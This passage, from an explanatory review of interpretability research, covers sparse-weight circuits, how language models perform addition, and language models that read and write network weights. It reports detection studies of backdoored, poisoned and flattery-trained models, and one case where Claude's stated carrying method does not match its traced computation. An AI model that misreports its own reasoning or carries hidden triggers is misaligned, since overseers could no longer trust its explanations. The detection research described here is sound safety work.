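| Dense, Pythia-70m | Varied text | 0.4% |

The two networks trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse networks, 12 to 31 percent. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for passing on a single new sample, which are 17 to 35 percent for sparse networks and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The abstract's range apparently also comes from a looser count, since its upper end is twice the highest robust rate. Changing the language model that writes the conditions can change the percentages by up to about 30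 points, but the four networks stayed in the same order with every model tried.

### When a weight matters and what it computes

The test supports a narrower claim than the abstract, which describes these conditions as identifying what a weight is used for. For one weight in the Python network, the condition "the token is 'import' or 'from'" had a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of 0, so deleting the weight does damage on those two words and almost nowhere else. The condition doesn't show whether the weight makes the right continuation more likely or a wrong one less likely, or which later parts depend on it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that they measure when a weight is active, not what it computes.

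The conditions can still correct a vague label. One neuron in the Python network seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights matter for different kinds of number, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story network, a neuron is active on verbs of speech like "whispered". Some of its input weights matter on "thought" and "believed", where they lower its activation. A list of the neuron's most active texts would not show this.

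The result also depends on what a condition may contain. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with the best condition that used only the current token, because a quotation mark can open or close a string. When the condition could also use the previous eight tokens, the weight scored 0.83. Weights that depend on meaning or on distant text would fail the test even if a person could describe them easily. Deleting one weight at a time can also miss a weight's role if other weights can compensate for its loss.

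### From readable networks to ordinary ones

The rates of 1.5 and 0.4 percent suggest that rules for single weights mostly don't carry over to dense networks. A likely reason is that a dense neuron mixes what many neurons would compute separately in a sparse network. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model in which few neurons were active at a time and most were readable. They then trained a narrower dense layer to imitate one of the model's MLP layers, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of that layer's neurons.

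The algorithms in sparse networks might carry over to dense ones even if the individual weights don't. Gao and colleagues report that sparse and dense networks tend to have high losses on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.93 between their losses, compared with 0.94 for two dense networks. Because this compares only outputs, they also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one to compare their internal computations. Before every attention and MLP layer, "bridges" translate the activations of each network into those of the other. Training also required the predictions to stay accurate when a run switched from one network to the other partway through.

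They then changed the sparse network's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to translate this change for the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense network treat a line with "return" like one with "while", had a weaker effect. These edits show that the bridge finds directions that influence the dense network, though possibly through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

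*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained network's dense weights instead and approximates each matrix by a product of two sparse ones. Applied to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, this left about a third as many nonzero weights as before. After further training of those weights, the loss was 3.44. A network trained to be sparse from the start reached 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit found in the network trained to be sparse did little or no harm, so sparse training doesn't guarantee that pruning will find a necessary circuit. The converted network did better on this test, but after the extra training it is no longer exactly GPT-2.

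Dense networks also contain connections that a reader is better off ignoring. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and next-token scores. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection only makes the model's predictions worse. They call such connections interference weights and attribute them to the narrow residual stream that all connections share. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao considers the absence of interference weights the main advantage of training with few weights.

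Rewriting the network turned its 2.9 million weights into 331 million connections. Turner and colleagues could delete the 70 percent of connections with the least effect while raising the loss by only about 0.01. But in a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped the predictions on average, and even without the useless and harmful ones, tens of millions would be left to interpret. The researchers suspect that far fewer would be left if the network were described in terms of other units, such as parts of speech instead of single tokens.

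## How large language models add numbers

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Addition is a convenient test of how well researchers can describe these models, because the right answer is always known and there are only 10,000 addition problems with two whole numbers below 100. Researchers can run a model on all of them and plot how any neuron responds. Many models also treat a number such as 95 as a single token and produce the whole answer in one step, without writing down any digits or carries first.

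### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J perform the four basic arithmetic operations. To find which parts of a model affect its answer, they replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with those from a different problem. In Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, are enough to do this.

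Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. In "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but several can together. If one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers from 130 to 165, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise.

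An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic. A neuron matched a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems the heuristic covers.

Removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95 percent to an average of 66 percent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Nikankin and colleagues also used the heuristics to predict which neurons a particular problem needs. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

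The heuristics are less useful for predicting mistakes, because a list of the ones that match a problem doesn't show whether the model will solve it. On average, the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively. They began their analysis with how the models represent numbers, approximating the residual stream at the position of a number a by a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This extends a helix, which combines a line with one circle, to four circles sharing one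 line.

On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding the angles that represent them, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
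| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

A straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers distinguishes 95 from 195. The line alone would be enough if it were perfectly precise, but small errors would easily turn 95 into 94 or 96. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such a line and added numbers along it, they got fewer than 20 percent of the sums below 100 right, although the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997). GPT-J itself gets more than 80 percent of them right.

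They also tested the helix by intervention. In a run on a different sum, they replaced the activations at the first number with those for a, which raised the logit of the right answer for a by 8.34 at the best layer. The nine-part approximation raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

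In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the first two helices, so it is still a hypothesis that the model adds their angles. The helix for a + b fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama3.1-8B uses other methods too, perhaps because its MLP neurons multiply two weighted sums.

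The account helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent were too low by exactly 10 and 28 percent were too high by exactly 10. The logits of the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 below and 10 above the right answer also score highly. Missed carries do not appear to explain the answers that were 10 too low, which were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry.

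### How to make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains Anthropic's method for drawing a graph of the steps that lead a model from one prompt to one output token. The method isn't specific to arithmetic.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP layers with sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
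2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation. Hold these fixed.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the original MLP layer, add an error term that makes up the difference.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the strength of the connection. With everything else fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its input.
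5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. The standard setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at a cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

After step 3, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this is no evidence for the graph, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. Without error terms, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model led to the same top token as the original in only 50 percent of cases. (The test used prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.)

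The graph also leaves out the weights of the original MLP layers, and the transcoder may produce those layers' outputs by different steps. The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns either. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the important step in an induction head.

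Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. One layer after such a change, the effects in the original model and the replacement model were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they became less similar over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers kept attention fixed during these tests and usually chose the layers where a change had the largest effect.

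### Two paths for 36 + 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows Claude 3.5 Haiku working out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for last digits of 6 and 9 activate one for sums that end in 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, only 95 fits both. The full diagram also has a path of intermediate precision.

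Both paths go through what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They explain why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Suppose a neuron receives f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and is active if the total is positive. For any f and g,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

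If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must be positive, so the neuron is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't detect a sum of 5 in one step.

The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Reversing the sign of the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path and left the path for the rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91 rather than the expected 92, whose last digit would come from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

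Better evidence comes from text that isn't an arithmetic problem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

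### The model's explanation of its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation, then asked how it got 95. The model replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt, with no sign of the method the model described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

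The explanation is right that 6 + 9 gives a last digit of 5, but the graph doesn't support the carrying it describes. The tens digit seems to come from the rough size of the sum instead. This is a single example, and the graph covers only part of the model, so a carry could still happen in the part it leaves out.

### Testing the method on a known mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published examples are the successes. Checking whether such insight is correct requires a case where the mechanism is already known. Goodfire's 2025 *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to such a case in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had found MLP neurons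 that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the starting year.

The transcoder found features related to large numbers, but many didn't behave like these neurons. The most influential feature for the answer 18 mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it promoted 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature worked only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

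Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and averaging over several might have given a cleaner result. Feature splitting could also be why the result wasn't cleaner. If this transcoder split a general comparison into special cases, the transcoder for Haiku may have split addition in the same way, making Haiku's addition look more like a lookup table than it is.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids this problem by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found neurons for the last digit of the sum and for its tens digit, and confirmed that they contribute to the output. So features of this kind needn't be artefacts of a transcoder, at least in that model.

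### Do the accounts conflict?

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(s − 75)/100), where s is the sum, and is active when this value exceeds 0.58. It is active for sums from 60 to 90 and from 160 to 190, though a linear term could remove the second range. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic for a range of results, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a cosine with a period of 100. A neuron with a period of 10 would respond to sums with certain last digits.

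Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that both descriptions fit one group of neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model seems to add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could have moved around that circle. When the researchers copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

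Just 28 neurons in layer 18 compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. They fall into groups with different periods, and each neuron writes to the circle whose period matches that of its own activations. Although each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own, together they produce a representation much like the helix.

In the reverse experiment, activations copied from the question about August into an addition problem made the model answer 14, but sometimes 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it processes months, because the sums are always small. The circles fit this explanation because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

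Ameisen and colleagues describe the features in Anthropic's two paths as high-precision and low-precision versions of the calculation on the helix. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the addition circuit as parallel calculations that are each ambiguous alone but together determine the answer, and this description applies to all three accounts.

The studies still disagree on some points. Haiku has features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which don't fit a formula with a few cosines. Nikankin and colleagues also deny that the models use a single algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do. Settling this would require knowing how the models combine the two numbers, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

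### How much each account explains

The main figures for the three accounts measure different things.

| Account | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Llama3-8B | Right answer's logit, relative to the highest logit, when only the circuit works normally | 96% |
| Heuristics | Llama3-8B | Important neurons that match a heuristic | 91% |
| Helix | GPT-J | Effect of the helix for the first number, compared with the full activations | 86% |
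| Helix | GPT-J | Accuracy with formulas for the neurons' inputs, compared with the real inputs | about 75% |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No comparable figure | – |

Nikankin and colleagues got the 96 percent by running the circuit's heads and MLP layers with their original weights. It shows that they found the right parts, but not that their heuristics describe those parts correctly. The 75 percent comes closer to testing a description, because Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of some 4,600 neurons with fitted formulas and set all other neurons to their averages. But each formula contains a + b as well as a and b, so the researchers supplied the sum themselves, and the test can't show how the model calculates it.

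Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified graphs are sufficient, because the graphs leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. None of the three accounts is a program that predicts the model's answer to every sum, including its wrong answers, so their match accuracy is unknown.

### Longer numbers

Models that write a long answer digit by digit start from the left, so they need to know each carry before they reach the columns that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

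In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, the quantity is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of 651. If the quantity were 1.98, a small error could push it past 2 and make the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues found that activations in the last layer vary smoothly with this quantity, and that errors cluster where it is close to a whole number. But the digit is largely determined by the last layer, so this evidence doesn't show how the model computes the estimate.

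Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models on sums of two long numbers, and all did poorly as the numbers got longer. Sometimes a model misaligned the two numbers. Other times it carried when the digits added up to 9, or failed to carry when they added up to 10. Together, these alignment and carrying errors accounted for 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

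The errors on close carries were largely consistent with an independent chance p of failing at each one. If errors are independent in this way, a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p is 2 percent, a sum with ten close carries has an 82 percent chance of being right. A noisy estimate of the carry would produce mistakes near the threshold, but outputs alone can't confirm that these models make such an estimate. GPT-J's errors on two-digit sums had a different cause, so an account of how one model adds short numbers may not apply to another model or to longer sums.

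## Language models that read weights and write the description

People planned nearly all the analyses described so far, even when language models wrote the labels or proposed the rules. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) left the planning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the weights of small networks as printed numbers and asked what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. The MIT group uses "weight-space programming" to mean that a general-purpose language model reads or changes a network's weights directly, without training the network. The post appeared on 2 November, and several groups tested its claims within days.

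### What Astra could read

In the best-known experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple arcade game on a 10-by-10 board. Without tools or a list of possible games, it answered "Breakout" with a stated confidence of 99 percent. The table lists all the reading experiments, as described in a replication, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026).

| Networks | What Astra could use | Result |
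|---|---|---|
| Four game players | Printed weights only | Named all four games |
| Three image generators | Printed weights only | Named the shape that each one draws, but as an outline when the real shapes are filled |
| Three small language models, middle layers only | Python | Named the training language in 6 of 6 attempts and listed exactly the heads that copy earlier text |
| Two versions of a language model, one trained to flatter users | Python | Failed to pick the flatterer in 4 of 4 attempts |
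| Three such pairs | Python and attention patterns on texts of its choice | Picked the flatterer in all three |

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues that reading raw numbers and analysing a network with code should be treated separately. The result on copying heads came from analysis with code, and it is the best supported because Takehi and colleagues had measured which heads copy. Astra found these heads by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues had used in 2021 and that nobody had mentioned to Astra. The other results rest on few cases. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that someone guessing would pick the flatterer in all three pairs one time in eight.

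Kundu repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks. Claude's answers included the right copying head in all 15 runs. But when asked for the training language, it answered "English" all 15 times, although two of the three networks had been trained on Python code and romanised Japanese.

### Reading with and without a calculator

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how much the tools matter. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted one relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds 6. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduces the network. They counted the relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right sign and at least half its strength.

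Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only 8 of 12 on networks with 3,457. When it failed, it had calculated the network's slope for one average patient and extended it as a straight line, which can't show a threshold elsewhere. When it could run Python, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs, it did just as well by querying the network's predictions without seeing any weights. The formulas therefore describe the network's outputs, like the trees that Craven and Shavlik grew by querying a network, and their accuracy isn't evidence about the steps the network uses to compute those outputs.

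One control suggests that Astra, working without tools, was reading the weights and not just recognising a familiar pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang shuffled the hidden units of two small networks and, for half of the units, reversed the signs of both the input and output weights. The sign changes leave the function unchanged because the units use tanh, and tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Astra recovered the same relationships at almost the same strengths as before.

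### A map of the board in the first layer

Astra read the game-playing networks without tools, even though they have five times as many weights as the clinical networks on which it became unreliable. This is largely because of how their inputs are laid out. Each network has 500 inputs, one for every square of the board in each of five channels, and the prompt labels the channels by role, such as the player, moving objects and rewards. Two hidden layers of 32 units each follow, so the first layer holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Each of these 16,000 weights applies to an input for a known square and kind of object.

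During training, the change to the weight from an input x to a hidden unit is proportional to x · δ, where δ measures how the loss depends on that unit's weighted sum. If no moving object ever enters a square, x is always 0 there, and the 32 weights from that input keep their small starting values. The overall size of those weights,

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

is therefore small for unused squares and usually larger for the others. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted this number for every square with three lines of Python. In the Breakout network, the player's channel shows a horizontal line at the bottom, which is the paddle. Goedecke argues that a person could name at least three of the four games from such pictures.

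Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 runs, and the accuracy of both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix. To test whether the models read more than the map, the researchers trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times.

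| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action hits a mole | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the name of the game | That doing nothing hits a mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it | A goal in the bottom row, moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter stays in one row, and "up" and "down" fire shots | The single row and, in one run, the shooting | The shooting in two runs, and in every run that missed shots come back round the board |

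Astra read the map from the weights rather than guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a hundredth as long, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. In the run where it discovered the shooting, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights although the player never left its row. Usually, though, it filled in what the map left out by assuming the game was a familiar one, and it called the asteroid game Frogger all three times.

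### Names from familiar datasets

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) looked for the same habit in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text and had no tools or class names. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. Claude correctly named the dataset with 90 percent confidence and correctly observed that the final weights separate these two groups of outputs.

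Ahmed then permuted the labels, which moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 but changed nothing else about the network. Someone who traced the weights back to features of the images could still tell that these four outputs were vehicles, even though those positions hold animals in the standard order. Claude found the group at its new outputs, so it had read the final layer, but it then concluded that the classes were in the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, including automobile and truck, which it took for deer and horse.

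When Ahmed scrambled the values within each array of weights, Claude noticed that the two groups were gone and lowered its confidence to 45 percent. It still guessed CIFAR-10 and didn't notice the scrambling. Less familiar datasets gave these results:

| Training images | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10 |
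| Satellite pictures of six kinds of land | 99.6% | Animals from CIFAR-10 |

In the satellite network, Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green favours output 4, which stands for trees, but it mislabelled that output "frog".

Its calculations were often better than its labels. For the Japanese characters, it worked out that the images were probably grey, although the prompt described them as colour. A grey image has three identical colour channels, so training changes the three matching weights by the same amount and the differences between them do not change. The usual starting weights for this layer lie between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so no difference can exceed 2/√27, or 0.385. The largest difference was 0.367. The conclusion was right, but the evidence was weaker than it looked, because two of the fast-food networks also stayed below the limit despite being trained on colour photographs.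 Training had barely changed their weights.

Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for anyone. The networks' shape alone doesn't explain the answers. Claude gave different answers for photograph and character classifiers with the same number of inputs and outputs, so it was reading something in the weights. The permuted labels show that it got the class names somewhere else.

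### When the weights settle the answer

Models that can run code do much better, at least on certain questions. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks that involve analysing, changing or constructing small networks. The model Astra could write programs to analyse the weights, but it could not train or fit anything and could run a network at most 50 times. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 task instances.

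| What determines the right answer | All tasks | Tasks that ask for a property of a network |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 40 of 40 |
| The weights and a stated statistical assumption | 256 of 271 | 20 of 20 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra doesn't get | 514 of 742 | 65 of 126 |

The counts leave out 149 further misses because nobody had demonstrated a solution within the rules. Including them lowers the overall pass rate from 83 to 76 percent.

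In one task whose answer can be determined from the weights, a recurrent network contains six counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output takes to repeat. Running the network doesn't help much, because one permitted run covers only 1,024 steps, while three counters with periods of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 take 999,999,000 steps to return to their starting point together. Astra read the periods from the weights and combined them with the Chinese remainder theorem. It passed all 20 instances without running a network.

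In one task with unseen photographs, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier for dog and cat breeds so that each new class covers two similar breeds. It failed because, in all ten instances, it gave the new class roughly the average of the two breeds' weights and submitted the result without testing it. Suppose a photograph of the first breed scores 8 with that breed's weights and 2 with the other's. The averaged weights give it a score of 5, so a third class that scores 6 wins. Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature gives at least 8, because the features are never negative. This rule passes in eight of the ten instances, and Astra also found it after the researchers added to the task description that the features are never negative.

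Later models make fewer of these mistakes. On 30 instances from ten tasks, Astra passed 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. On the 15 instances with unseen photographs, Astra passed 1 and Astra 6.2 passed 14. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had picked instances on which Astra did worst, so Astra would probably have scored somewhat higher on a second attempt, but is unlikely to have reached 29. Other groups' findings about Astra's failures may therefore already be out of date. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 other tasks and found that they could read small networks but couldn't tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

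### Looking for hidden behaviour

Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra as an auditor. They gave it the printed weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which had learned to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run code.

It picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, a result that guessing would match or beat 17 percent of the time. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. In the 10 runs with examples mixed in throughout, it pointed to rare tokens whose weights had changed from their starting values in only one of the models, and mistook these tokens for the trigger. Their weights had probably changed because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary.

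In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model specifically to read weights. Their oracle has 3 billion parameters and takes rows of weight matrices as input instead of words, each with a marker for the matrix it comes from. The networks it reads are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights. They gave the oracle new networks throughout training, so it couldn't memorise them.

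Kabra and colleagues first tried to train the oracle, a language model, to calculate a network's output, but with a full MLP layer its accuracy stalled at 45 percent. Such a layer returns h + MLP(h), and a classifier that uses only h and not the weights is right 45.1 percent of the time, so the oracle had apparently learned this shortcut. The researchers then split the calculation so that the oracle performs five multiplications by a weight matrix, one at a time, and ordinary code does everything in between. This gave 99 percent accuracy on new networks, which shows that a language model can learn to use weights it has never seen, although the code put the steps together.

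An oracle trained for auditing answered 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention layer. Its training networks had harmless defects and no backdoors. In a test on networks with one type of backdoor, the oracle gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93 percent of the time. With four types, including some designed to evade detection, the figure was 81 percent. A hand-made statistic did slightly better than the oracle on the backdoor type it suited best, but no better than chance on two others, where the oracle got 74 and 77 percent.

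The oracle flags 20 percent of clean networks at a setting that catches 94 percent of backdoors of the first type. If 10 of 1,000 networks had such a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of those and 198 clean ones. It also picks its answers from a short fixed list, so it can flag a network but not describe what the network does.

### From weights to Python

A program describes a network much more fully than a name or a warning does, and it is easy to test. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write the weights of networks that play Breakout from the game's rules and code, in one reply and without tools. They then gave the weights of one of these networks to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate session of Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both models had the game's code and could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

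Both models finished within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. According to both programs, two units track the direction of the ball, and four others work out where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot, and the bricks have no influence. This agrees with the design notes Astra wrote along with the weights, which is evidence that the programs describe the network's steps correctly as well as its moves. The two models also produced matching programs when the researchers told them nothing about the game.

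The same two models decompiled Breakout networks written by three other language models. Two of these networks play badly, and the decompiled programs reproduced every move, including the bad ones. But language models wrote every network that Goworek and colleagues report decompiling, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a network trained to play Breakout.

### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

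Descriptions in words are harder to test than programs. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, test them by rebuilding the network from its description. They had language models write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and four language tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session wrote a new network from only the description and the task.

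On the algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was 100 percent accurate on 2,000 new examples. The originals were too, so any correct network would have matched them, even without a description. A comparison of size with control networks, which were rebuilt from the task alone, is more informative. Networks rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals (geometric mean), compared with 2,043 times for the controls, so the descriptions clearly conveyed something about the design. On the language tasks, where the originals make mistakes, the rebuilt networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for the controls.

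A successful rebuild shows that the text contains enough information, together with what the model already knows, to reproduce the behaviour. It can't show that the text is the only correct account. One of the networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B by repeatedly replacing them with

|A − B| and min(A, B)

until one is zero. From 12 and 18 it gets 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, and the answer is 6. A description based on division with remainders would be wrong about these steps, but a network rebuilt from it would give the same answers and also score 100 percent.

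The test examples also limit what the result shows. The network repeats its step 1,000 times, which is just enough for three-digit numbers, since 999 and 998 reach 1 and 0 at the thousandth step. Starting from 1,500 and 1, it would only have reached 500 and 1 after 1,000 steps. The description "computes the greatest common divisor" is therefore not true for all whole numbers, but tests on three-digit numbers would never reveal this.

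### Why written networks are easier to decompile

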